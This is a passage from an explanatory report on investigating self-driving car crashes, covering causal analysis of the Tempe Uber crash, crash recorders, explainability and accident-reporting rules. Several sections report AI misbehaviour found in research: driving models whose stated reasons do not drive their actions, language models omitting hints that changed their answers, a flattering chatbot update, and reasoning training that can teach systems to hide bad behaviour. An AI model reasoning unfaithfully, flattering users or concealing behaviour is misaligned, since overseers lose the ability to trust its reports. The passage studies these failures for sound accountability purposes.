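The model is too simple to describe what happened in Tempe because it has one variable for everything Uber did. When that variable is true, Uber's software changes the car's course and Volvo's brake is off. When it is false, the software does nothing, but Volvo's brake works if Volvo has enabled it. In reality, Uber's system had switched off Volvo's brake, and Uber's own software also failed to avoid Herzberg. Using a separate variable for each of these facts solves the problem and makes switching off the brake a cause. Volvo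 then appears to have had no influence, but it had made it possible for Uber to design the car so that the brake would switch off. A model that included this decision could make Volvo a cause again. Although the equations are precise, the causes they identify depend on what someone chooses to include.

Simple counterfactual tests can also miss causes when they change only one factor at a time. In one of Kacianka's examples, Alice is texting at the wheel when Bob runs a red light, and they crash. Bob would have caused the crash even if Alice had been paying attention, so her texting doesn't count as a cause under a test that changes only her behaviour. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles such cases by considering combinations of factors. Uber's braking settings also need to be considered together, because changing either the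 delay or the build-up limit alone would have achieved little.

### When several agents contribute

Driverless fleets make it more likely that a crash will have two causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, a map service and a remote assistant might both report a closed lane as open, and a taxi might then enter the lane and hit a road worker. If either message alone would have sent the taxi into the lane, a simple test that removes one message at a time would clear both senders.

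*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to investigate cases like this among teams of AI agents, robots and people. Every agent signs its messages and identifies the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can secretly alter. After an accident, AUDITA first discards any command whose effects never reached the accident. For example, it rules out the map service if the taxi never received the service's message. It then looks for the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the accident, and replays events without them to check.

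Each cause gets a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the analyst adds the number of actions that have to change to the number of other facts that have to be held fixed, then divides 1 by the sum. In the taxi example, preventing the accident means changing both messages, so each sender gets one half. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, so a court could not simply use them to divide damages. In a simple model of the Tempe crash, where either an attentive driver or a working Volvo brake would have prevented it, the driver's inattention and the decision to switch off the brake would both score 1.

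AUDITA keeps causation apart from culpability by reporting separately whether each agent broke a duty. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which a dishonest agent arranged for an innocent one to become an actual cause of the harm. AUDITA identified the innocent agent as a cause every time but never found it culpable. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, AUDITA blamed nobody, while language models acting as judges always blamed someone, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

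In live tests on teams of language models solving mathematics problems, AUDITA's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159 (zero is perfect), compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. Du and Chen have not tested it on cars or physical robots. It needs software that gives exactly the same result when replayed, which a fleet may not have, and it cannot detect influence outside the record, such as advice a remote assistant gets from a colleague in person. On ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language-model judges.

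The verdicts also depend heavily on the duties written down in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The verdict on Uber would also depend on the standard used. Arizona had almost no rules for testing with a person in the car, so Uber looks compliant by Arizona's standard but careless by aviation's normal standards of safety management.

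### Where to stop

The methods give mostly the same account of what happened in Tempe. All of them can start from the same timeline, and none supports the idea that the crash had a single cause. All of them require the analyst to consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They differ in how much they examine beyond the car and in whether they single out one cause as the most important.

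Investigators have to judge how far back to trace the causes of a crash. Herzberg crossed from a wide median where the city had laid brick paths in an X. They looked like a walkway, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After her death the city replaced the bricks with rocks. The Board described the paths but did not list them as a contributing factor, and it could not establish how she had reached the median. A road engineer might reasonably have listed the paths. The Board also traced Uber's use of a single safety driver to the company's wish to run more cars, but an investigator could go on to ask why Uber wanted more cars so quickly.

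The evidence gets weaker as investigators trace causes further back from the crash. They can rerun the braking software with one setting changed, and Thatcham could put a real Volvo on a test track, but nobody can test whether Herzberg would have survived if Uber had had a safety department in 2017. The missing checks and unenforced policies strongly support the conclusion that a poor safety culture contributed to her death, but it is still an inference. Yet a good safety department might have prevented many kinds of crash, while a corrected brake setting prevents only a few, so investigators who accept only the causes they can test will tend to recommend narrow repairs.

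A sensible rule is to keep tracing causes as long as there is good evidence for the next one and someone could act on it. Two careful teams could still apply this rule differently, so investigators should say where they stopped and why. This matters most when a company investigates itself, because it could leave out its own failures without saying anything false, as Uber could have done by stopping at the operator's phone use.

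## What a car must record and whether its decisions can be explained

Investigators could describe Elaine Herzberg's last seconds in detail because Uber's test car had stored its sensor data and Uber could play them back. Most cars store far less. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) points out that the clues would have to come from the car's own record of what it had observed and which road rules and signals it had acted on.

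Even if a car stores everything its cameras captured and its software computed, its designers may be unable to explain why it did not brake.

### Three kinds of record

| Recorder | What it stores | Questions it helps to answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder | Speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts, airbag timing and the change in speed on impact, usually from about 5 seconds before the crash | How fast was the car going? Did it brake? | Was a human or the system driving? What had the sensors detected? |
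| Recorder of who was in control | The date and time of each switch on or off, transition demand, driver override, emergency manoeuvre, serious failure and detected collision, and the software version | Who was driving? Did the car ask the user to take over? | What was on the road? Why did the system act as it did? |
| Full log | Raw sensor data, detected objects, predicted and planned paths, commands to the brakes and steering, the software version, and messages from remote assistants | What did the system detect, and when? What did it do next? | Why did a neural network produce that output? Why did people design it that way? |

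Crash recorders are older than automated driving and are usually built into the unit that controls the airbags. American rules do not require cars to have one, but they specify what any recorder must store and require the manufacturer to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale. The traditional minimum is two speed readings a second for five seconds. A December 2024 rule raises this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds in future cars.

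A crash recorder might have saved no data when the driverless taxi hit Tomas on the crossing. Under both the American and the UN rules, a recorder usually saves data only if an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne taxi travelling at 40 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h when it hits a man and a mattress that together weigh 100 kg. The UN rules add a trigger for cars with special pedestrian protection, such as a pop-up bonnet, but many cars lack such protection. Recorders are therefore least reliable when a car hits people outside it, who have the least protection.

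UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a recorder that logs whether the driver or the system was in control. It must have room for 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of driving. For many disputes this is the most useful record for its size, because it can disprove false claims by either the driver or the company about who was in control.

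The record is also rather coarse, because the regulation requires times only to the nearest second. In Ruth's crash in the fog, the takeover request sounded one second before the impact, and a recorded gap of one second could mean anything from a fraction of a second to almost two. The entries would also contain nothing about the fog, the unlit van or the relaxed visibility check.

A full log of a car's sensor data would be enormous. Eight two-megapixel cameras running at 30 frames a second produce about 5 terabytes of uncompressed video an hour. Companies compress the data, keep short extracts and overwrite the rest, so someone has to decide in advance which events to keep. California requires driverless cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and requires the data to be kept for three years.

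Some of the information investigators need is not stored in the car. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers of AI agents in general keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and give investigators access to the system. For a taxi fleet, the equivalent documentation would include the training data behind each software version and its test results. Those results would include the three late reactions in simulation eight months before Tomas's crash, which even a perfect log of the crash would not contain.

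### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, who imagined the two investigations of the cyclist's death, proposed in 2017 with the computer scientist Marina Jirotka that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the system's internal state, including its decisions. Winfield and Jirotka call it ethical because they think nobody can hold the makers and operators of a robot to account without such a record.

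Many companies already log this information for their own engineers. The proposal adds a common format that outsiders can read, so investigators do not depend on the manufacturer to interpret the data.

The idea suits a car whose software works in separate steps. Uber's log could show "vehicle", then "unknown object", then "bicycle", because the recognition software passed a label to the prediction software. A single large network may go from camera images to a planned path without producing any labels. Its designers can add an output that lists detected objects, but they have to check that the planned path depends on that list.

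Two standards specify parts of this in a form that a buyer or regulator could ask for, though companies don't have to follow either one unless a law or contract requires it. IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. For example, a user can ask why the system has just done something at level 3, and what it would do in a hypothetical situation at level 4. The standard does not set the level a car must reach. IEEE 1616.1, published in 2023, is narrower and covers data storage for automated driving.

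### What the new UN regulation adds

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems that goes further than Regulation 157. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it is built around a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these rules, it will be UN Regulation 185. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. A parallel text serves countries such as the United States, which do not use the UN's system of approvals. New UN regulations usually take effect about six months after the UN notifies governments, so few cars are likely to need the new recorder before 2027.

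A working document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises requires the recorder to timestamp events such as switching on or off, leaving the operating conditions and falling back to a safe stop. Around a trigger such as a collision, the recorder must also store continuous data on the car's motion and sensors. Before the forum adopted the regulation, its specialists agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The last round of amendments changed the recording requirements again, so details of the adopted text may differ.

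In Tempe, the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Seven seconds of recording would have been just enough to include that moment, but the five seconds of a traditional crash recorder would have missed it. Video alone would not have shown that the software kept changing its classification of her, so the recorder also has to store what the system detected. The specialists approved definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

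The same meeting left open whether the storage must survive a fire, which could otherwise destroy the only record of the worst crashes. It also did not settle how much a crash recorder and the new recorder would duplicate each other in the same car. In March the specialists were still discussing what counts as a near miss and how much recording one would help safety. If a taxi stops a few centimetres from a child, a recorder that reacts only to collisions would save no images. The British inspectors would have the power to investigate such a case but might find nothing to examine.

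Further changes to crash recorders are due in March 2027 and November 2028. The regulation does not cover driver assistance systems, so most of the new requirements will not help investigate crashes involving them. Investigators will still depend on whatever the manufacturer has chosen to log.

### Why a complete log may not be enough

On 29 August 2025, an automated bus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was travelling at about 20 km/h with a supervising driver on board when it suddenly swerved left. It hit a tree at about 10 km/h, and three people had minor injuries. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), a short account of the crash, explains that the control software had mistakenly read an old target position and steered back towards it. The collision-avoidance function also failed. Engineers found the flaw by analysing the logs and reproduced it in simulation.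 It had been there since the bus was in development.

This is about as good as a technical explanation gets. The engineers could identify the faulty instruction, show that it caused the swerve and correct it. The remaining question was why nobody had found the flaw before passengers got on.

A neural network has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A log can contain all of those numbers, the camera image and the output, so an engineer can repeat the arithmetic exactly. Doing so would confirm that the network's output was a plan to drive on, but it would not yield an explanation like "the mattress hid his shoulders", because no single number stands for a mattress or a shoulder.

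Developers with complete access can be just as puzzled. Ezell and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot far too flattering. The company's only explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

One common aid is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. A map of Tomas's crash might highlight the mattress. Engineers would then know which part of the image mattered, but not whether the network had misclassified the mattress as a road sign or had detected a man and predicted that he would stop. Some maps are also misleading. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the numbers a network had learned and found that several popular methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

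### Replaying the scene with something changed

A counterfactual test gives firmer evidence because it measures what the network does. The engineers first replay Tomas's crash unaltered and check that the taxi again brakes late. They then edit the mattress out of the video, leaving Tomas, the crossing and the dusk as they were. If the network now brakes three seconds earlier, the mattress affected when it braked. They can then test other changes, such as lowering the mattress so that Tomas's head is visible, replacing it with a sheet of plywood, or brightening the sky.

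Engineers need more than one edited replay, because editing can leave traces that a person would not notice but that affect the network. They therefore need control edits, such as removing a litter bin from the pavement, to measure how much the output changes when nothing relevant has changed. They should also repeat each edit many times with slight variations. If the taxi brakes early in 38 of 40 versions without the mattress and in 4 of 40 with it, that is convincing evidence that the mattress affected the braking, but engineers would learn very little from a result of 22 and 17.

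This method can show that large objects covering the upper body delay braking, but not why the network learned to behave that way. The answer is most likely in the training data. Engineers can search the data for similar scenes and count them. They can also estimate mathematically how much each training example contributed to a particular output, although these estimates are often unreliable for large networks.

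The most direct test is to add the missing kind of scene to the training data, retrain the network and replay the crash. But a network retrained on 5,000 pictures of people carrying furniture might improve because it had seen 5,000 more pedestrians, so the engineers should also train a second copy on 5,000 pictures of ordinary pedestrians and compare the two. Retraining a large driving network twice for one accident is expensive, and a company that only wants the problem to go away has little reason to pay for the second copy.

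### A parked bicycle in Eiheiji

The first accident on a Level 4 service in Japan shows how far a published explanation can account for what a learned system did. Since May 2023, small automated vehicles with a top speed of 12 km/h had been carrying passengers along a former railway line in the town of Eiheiji. On 29 October, one of them, moving at about 4 km/h, touched the pedal of a bicycle parked on the path. It made an emergency stop once it detected the contact, and none of the four passengers was hurt.

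Citing the town's findings, The Japan Times (2023) reported that the camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, though another sensor had recognised it. The service resumed in March 2024. That June, a news agency report published by Arab News, *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024), gave only the camera's failure as the cause.

The official findings contain a second cause. According to *合同会議 事務局資料* (2024), a presentation by Japan's economy ministry (METI), the vehicle's other sensors had detected an object, but near that spot the braking rule combined their detections with what the camera recognised. The designers had chosen this rule to suppress false alarms, such as from another automated vehicle coming the other way. Because the camera did not recognise a bicycle without a rider, the rule did not trigger a stop.

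In response to both causes, the operators trained the recognition software on more images of riderless bicycles and changed the braking rule so that the vehicle would stop for an object that other sensors had detected, even if the camera could not identify it. They also planned more signs telling people that automated vehicles used the path.

The extra images imply that the training data had contained too few riderless bicycles. This is an inference from the repair, but a plausible one, since a network trained mostly on bicycles with riders may learn to rely on the rider. METI lists the camera's failure as the cause, not a gap in the data, and does not report how many images were added or the result of any replay with the retrained software.

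Either repair should have been enough for this bicycle. More pictures of bicycles will not necessarily help with an empty wheelchair or a fallen branch, but the new braking rule covers any solid object that the other sensors can detect. The new rule also causes more unnecessary stops, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Uber suppressed braking in Tempe for much the same reason. A few unnecessary stops are acceptable at 12 km/h, but on a fast road they could cause rear-end collisions.

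The Eiheiji case is therefore some reason for optimism about learned systems. Nobody had to explain the network's inner workings to find a useful repair, because a human-written rule determined how the vehicle responded to the network's mistake. A car controlled entirely by one network may have no such rule to change.

### Cars that give their reasons in words

Some recent driving models write a short reason as they plan, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead". Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and produce both language and an action, usually a path for the next few seconds. If these reasons were reliable, Tomas's lawyer could read why the taxi had not slowed down.

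However, the sentence might have little to do with the path. A model that has learned from many examples what people say in a given scene can write a sensible sentence while planning the path by other means. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, calls this the risk of post-hoc rationalisation. The need for speed increases this risk, because long reasoning is too slow for driving, and training a model to be quicker may preserve its improved driving but not the link between its reasons and actions.

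Most experiments on whether a model's written reasoning affects its planned path change one thing and observe what else changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) makes two such changes. The first alters the text of the reasoning and measures how far the planned path moves. The second removes an object mentioned in the reasoning from the image, runs the model again, and compares the new reasoning and path with the old ones.

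The two tests can give different answers for the same drive. Suppose a model outputs the explanation "slowing for a cyclist." Changing the explanation to "the road is clear" has no effect on the driving, but erasing the cyclist from the image makes the car speed up. The explanation was accurate, because the cyclist did affect the driving. But the model produced the explanation and the driving separately from the same image, so the explanation could be wrong next time without any change in the driving.

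*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found roughly this pattern in current driving models. Its tests hid the camera images, the record of the car's recent motion or the model's written reasoning, and inserted different reasoning. The planned path depended mainly on the images and the car's motion, and the reasoning was "ornamental". The models appeared to produce the reasoning alongside the path instead of using it to choose the path.

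Two more general models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason, behaved differently, producing invented or almost motionless paths when they lost either the images or the reasoning. Inserting a different reason did not reliably steer them either, so their failure without the reasoning does not prove that they needed it. A model can break down because its input has an unfamiliar form, and researchers who only delete the text could easily mistake that breakdown for dependence on what the text said.

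The most worrying case is Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1. Nvidia presented the model in 2025 and reported that extra training had improved the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. Consistency here means that the stated reasoning matches the car's path, for example when both involve slowing down. In a later experiment, cited in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), some small changes to the camera images altered the model's actions so much that the car crashed, while its stated reasons stayed the same. An investigator reading the log of such a crash would find a sensible reason recorded alongside a path into another car.

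Language models that do not drive have the same weakness. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the test is good because the researchers knew why the answers had changed.

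Developers can try to train driving models to give more faithful reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a model with a reward that gives equal weight to how closely its path follows the correct one, how faithful its reasoning is according to a separate critic model called Pinocchio, and whether the reasoning has the required structure. The paper trains on American scenarios and compares this method with four others on about 20,000 German ones, so the model cannot succeed by remembering its training data.

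Such training may well produce reasons that fit the driving better. But one model is being trained to score well with another, and the experiment uses a third, Google's Gemini, to measure faithfulness. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that strong pressure on an AI system's written reasoning can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A car trained this way should therefore also have to pass tests like those in *CausalDriveBench*, which interfere with the reasoning and measure what the car does.

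*Seeing Is Not Steering* uses language in a more limited way. It leaves an existing planner unchanged, checks each stated fact against the scene, and traces every intervention resulting from a fact check to the statement that caused it. An investigator could verify those interventions one by one. However, the statements explain only the corrections, and the underlying planner is as hard to explain as before. Two other additions that improve its driving do not use the stated facts.

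For now, an investigator should treat the reason a car logs for a decision as a lead that a replay can confirm or refute. The reason is still worth recording. If the taxi logged "stopped vehicle ahead" while its camera was pointing at Tomas, engineers would know which replay to try first.

### Who needs what explained

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into three groups: end-users and the public, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. Accidents need a slightly finer division, because an engineer, an investigator, a court and a victim each need to know different things about the same collision.

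An engineer needs to reproduce the failure and identify a cause specific enough to fix. "The network brakes late when an object covers a pedestrian's head and shoulders" is a good explanation for this purpose, even if nobody knows how the network represents shoulders. Finding such an explanation requires the raw sensor data and the exact software version.

Investigators need that finding too, but they also have to explain how a car with this weakness came to be carrying passengers and determine whether other fleets share it. They should make clear how sure they are of each point. Japan's accident investigation committee for automated vehicles does this systematically. Its no-blame report on a bus that hit someone in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), uses a different verb for each of four grades of certainty: definite, almost certain, likely, and possible but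 not likely. The scheme would work well for learned systems. Replays might show that the mattress almost certainly delayed the braking, while the claim that more training pictures would have prevented the crash might be likely at best.

A court needs only enough evidence to apply a legal rule, but both sides must be able to challenge that evidence. If the rule compares the taxi with a careful human driver, the video may be enough, without an explanation of how the network works. If Tomas has to prove a design defect, his expert needs to run her own replays, since the company could otherwise present only the edits that helped its case. The car's stated reasons are risky evidence because a jury might treat a fluent explanation from its computer like a confession, when the explanation may have had no effect on the driving.

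Tomas himself probably wants to know whether the car detected him, whether it could have stopped, whether anyone knew about the weakness, and what has changed since. Somebody could explain all this without a diagram of a neural network, but they would also need to be able to answer his follow-up questions. Sending him a technical report would not achieve accountability as Omeiza and colleagues describe it, which is an exchange in which one side asks for answers and for things to be put right, and the other responds and accepts responsibility where necessary.

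Victims of ordinary crashes in Britain often get less. Arnold and Perren note that the police do not publish their final reports, and that minor collisions may get no real investigation from anyone. In fatal cases a family liaison officer keeps relatives informed, but whether they hear about a support charity often depends on that officer. Arnold and Perren recommend that the regulator of automated vehicles work closely with such charities, because the police may have little role when no human was driving.

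### Privacy and trade secrets

A car that records more also reveals more about people who have done nothing wrong. Omeiza and colleagues point out that anyone who can track a self-driving car can work out where its passengers go, which routes they use and when. The outside cameras also film pedestrians without their consent. American police have used warrants to get footage from driverless taxis for investigations unrelated to the taxis' driving.

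Lawmakers have dealt with this partly by limiting what a recorder stores. European Union rules forbid crash recorders from storing information that could identify the car or its owner, which suits research on thousands of crashes. Investigators of a single crash can still connect the data to the car because they remove the recorder from it themselves. German law, however, requires a car with automated driving to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the human and the system. These data can normally be kept for up to six months, or three years if the car has been in an accident.

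Limiting how data is used can protect people without losing evidence. One Japanese plan, described in the Digital Agency's *Sub-Working Group on Social Rules for automated driving vehicles*, would share data on accidents and near misses as far as necessary, but only to investigate causes and prevent accidents. Under this rule, it is easy to justify recording fourteen seconds of images around a collision, but much harder to justify continuous video of every journey, even though it might help to find near misses. A sensible compromise is to keep the continuous video briefly in the car and save only the parts around hard braking or a sudden swerve.

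Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. Arnold and Perren expect commercial sensitivity to be a challenge for investigators, who must be able to obtain and interpret the data from these technologies. The strength of this objection depends on the information. The time at which a driver switched a system on is hardly a trade secret. A log of detected objects reveals something about how well the software works, but mostly on one short stretch of road. The trained network may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor could copy it if it were disclosed.

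Investigators rarely need to take a copy of the network away from the company. They can choose the edits for a replay and watch the company run them on its own computers. The car can store a digital fingerprint of its software, which investigators can compare with the fingerprint of the program being tested to check that the company has not substituted a better version. This works only if the company cooperates and the investigators have the skill to choose revealing tests. The published explanation can usually omit the company's secrets. METI described both causes of the Eiheiji collision in a few lines, without publishing any code.

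## What makes companies disclose what happened

Investigators can replay a crash only if the company gives them the recording, and they learn that an engineer doubted the software only if somebody tells them. To get this information, supporters of no-blame investigation would protect the people who talk, as Britain's restrictions on inspectors' evidence are meant to do, while supporters of liability would compel companies to disclose the facts and punish those that hide them. Aviation has about fifty years of experience with protecting people who talk, and American regulators have required reports on self-driving cars nationwide since 2021.

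### Protection in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to this crash.

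The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. The space agency NASA runs the system, so pilots do not have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend their licences. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the waiver of penalties that people get in return for reporting. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

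By about 2002, NASA ASRS had received more than 558,000 reports, or roughly 1,800 a month. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The waiver is unlikely to explain this growth, because it existed throughout. Easier filing and encouragement from employers probably matter more.

Figures for American air traffic controllers also suggest that a scheme's design matters. Controllers could already report confidentially before they had a programme of their own, but between 2001 and 2011 they never sent ASRS more than 1,689 reports a year directly. In 2010, after a transitional year in 2009, a voluntary programme designed for controllers brought in 8,474 reports, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. That was about five times as many as in the best earlier year.

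Denmark comes closest to a before-and-after test of protecting people who report safety problems. In 1997 the Danish aviation regulator had to release the contents of safety reports under the freedom of information act. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen, who was a director there. Parliament responded in 2001 with a new law, which SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics must report safety problems, and those who do so within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over the event. People who fail to report risk a fine, and breaching a reporter's confidentiality is an offence. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

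Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% in the system's first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, in a country with about 1,700 registered aircraft. Roughly a quarter came from air traffic control and included many events of a type nobody had reported before.

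The 75% rise in reports is not clear evidence that immunity works, because the law introduced a duty to report at the same time. Reports may also have been unusually low before the law. If they were still at half their 1996 level when it took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level.

The fall in 1998 is better evidence, because the main change was that people filing reports had lost their confidentiality. FlightGlobal described a similar reaction among Dutch controllers after police prosecuted three of them in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport. Dekker and Laursen found the same pattern more widely, with reports rising sharply when schemes became confidential and falling sharply or stopping when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had filed the reports.

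More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying. After a Danish campaign in autumn 2002 against aircraft straying onto runways, the number of such events reported in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Pilots probably reported more of these mistakes at first and made fewer of them later, but the counts alone don't show how much each change contributed.

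### How far the comparison with aviation goes

A pilot who misheard an instruction may be the only person who knows about it, but a driverless taxi records its own mistakes, so the company usually has evidence of a crash even if nobody reports it. The aviation evidence is therefore most relevant to things that only individuals know, such as when a remote assistant nearly sends a car into a closed lane or a tester suspects that the simulated pedestrians are too easy to detect.

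Both the American and the Danish schemes exclude accidents from immunity, so they provide little evidence that immunity would make anyone more candid after a serious crash. Anonymity is also harder to achieve in a small industry. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing airport approach, but a report about a driverless taxi stopping on a railway crossing in Phoenix would almost identify the company.

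Even within aviation, few people want to protect everyone from punishment. GAIN Working Group E, whose members came from airlines, unions and regulators, called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because employees would not respect an amnesty for sabotage or recklessness. It preferred a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes safely and know which behaviour will still be punished. One of its tests, from James Reason, is whether an equally competent and motivated person could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

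An engineer who overlooked one bad result among thousands before the driverless taxi hit Tomas would probably pass this test. The manager who postponed the retraining is a harder case. If other managers at the company would have done the same, the test points to how the company makes decisions, which punishing one manager would not change.

### What American companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106, and covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its system switched off just before the collision.

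| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
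| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, even if that notice is an unverified allegation. If important details change after a five-day report, the company must submit an update the following month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

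Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update the report within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle, file duplicate reports of the same crash, or file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

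Most of these changes seem reasonable, since four extra days matter little if the company preserves its data. Losing reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car matters more. Koopman's imaginary robotaxi that brakes too suddenly would have many such crashes. NHTSA replies that minor bumps seldom give it anything to act on. That is probably true of one bump, but several hundred in one fleet could reveal a braking problem. The loss may be modest in practice, because even minor damage to a car covered in sensors can cost more than the $1,000 threshold.

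In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged for now. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses or the number of miles each fleet drives, so the reports alone cannot show whether one company's cars crash more often per mile than another's. It also rejected independent verification of the reports, arguing that this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police records, press coverage and complaints, and can investigate further.

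### What companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the company's own narrative of the crash. To withhold part of the narrative, the company has to bracket the specific words and justify the request. NHTSA can reject the request, but it publishes the report without the disputed information in the meantime.

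These three items are among the most useful for understanding a crash. Without them, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist at 20 mph in daylight but not what either of them was doing, or whether the company had designed the car for that road. Tesla has withheld the narratives of many of its crashes, while Waymo has generally left its own unredacted. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that some technical details deserve protection but that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. This distinction is reasonable, because a sentence saying that the car turned left across a cyclist's path would do little to help a competitor copy the software.

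The notice rule leaves another gap, because a company has to report only the crashes it hears about. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the process to detect crashes. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of deaths in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators called a month after that crash.

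Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition, noting that it covers information from any source. But that does not help when a company has received no information, and it gives companies a reason not to look for crashes. A company that monitors its cars closely will also report more crashes than one that does not, even if their cars are equally safe.

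### What the press misses

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database to check how much the public would learn from the press alone. The database, a public collection that relies mainly on press coverage, contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 press reports.

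From 2019, when the two sets of records overlapped, the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The monthly numbers were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation to only 0.199.

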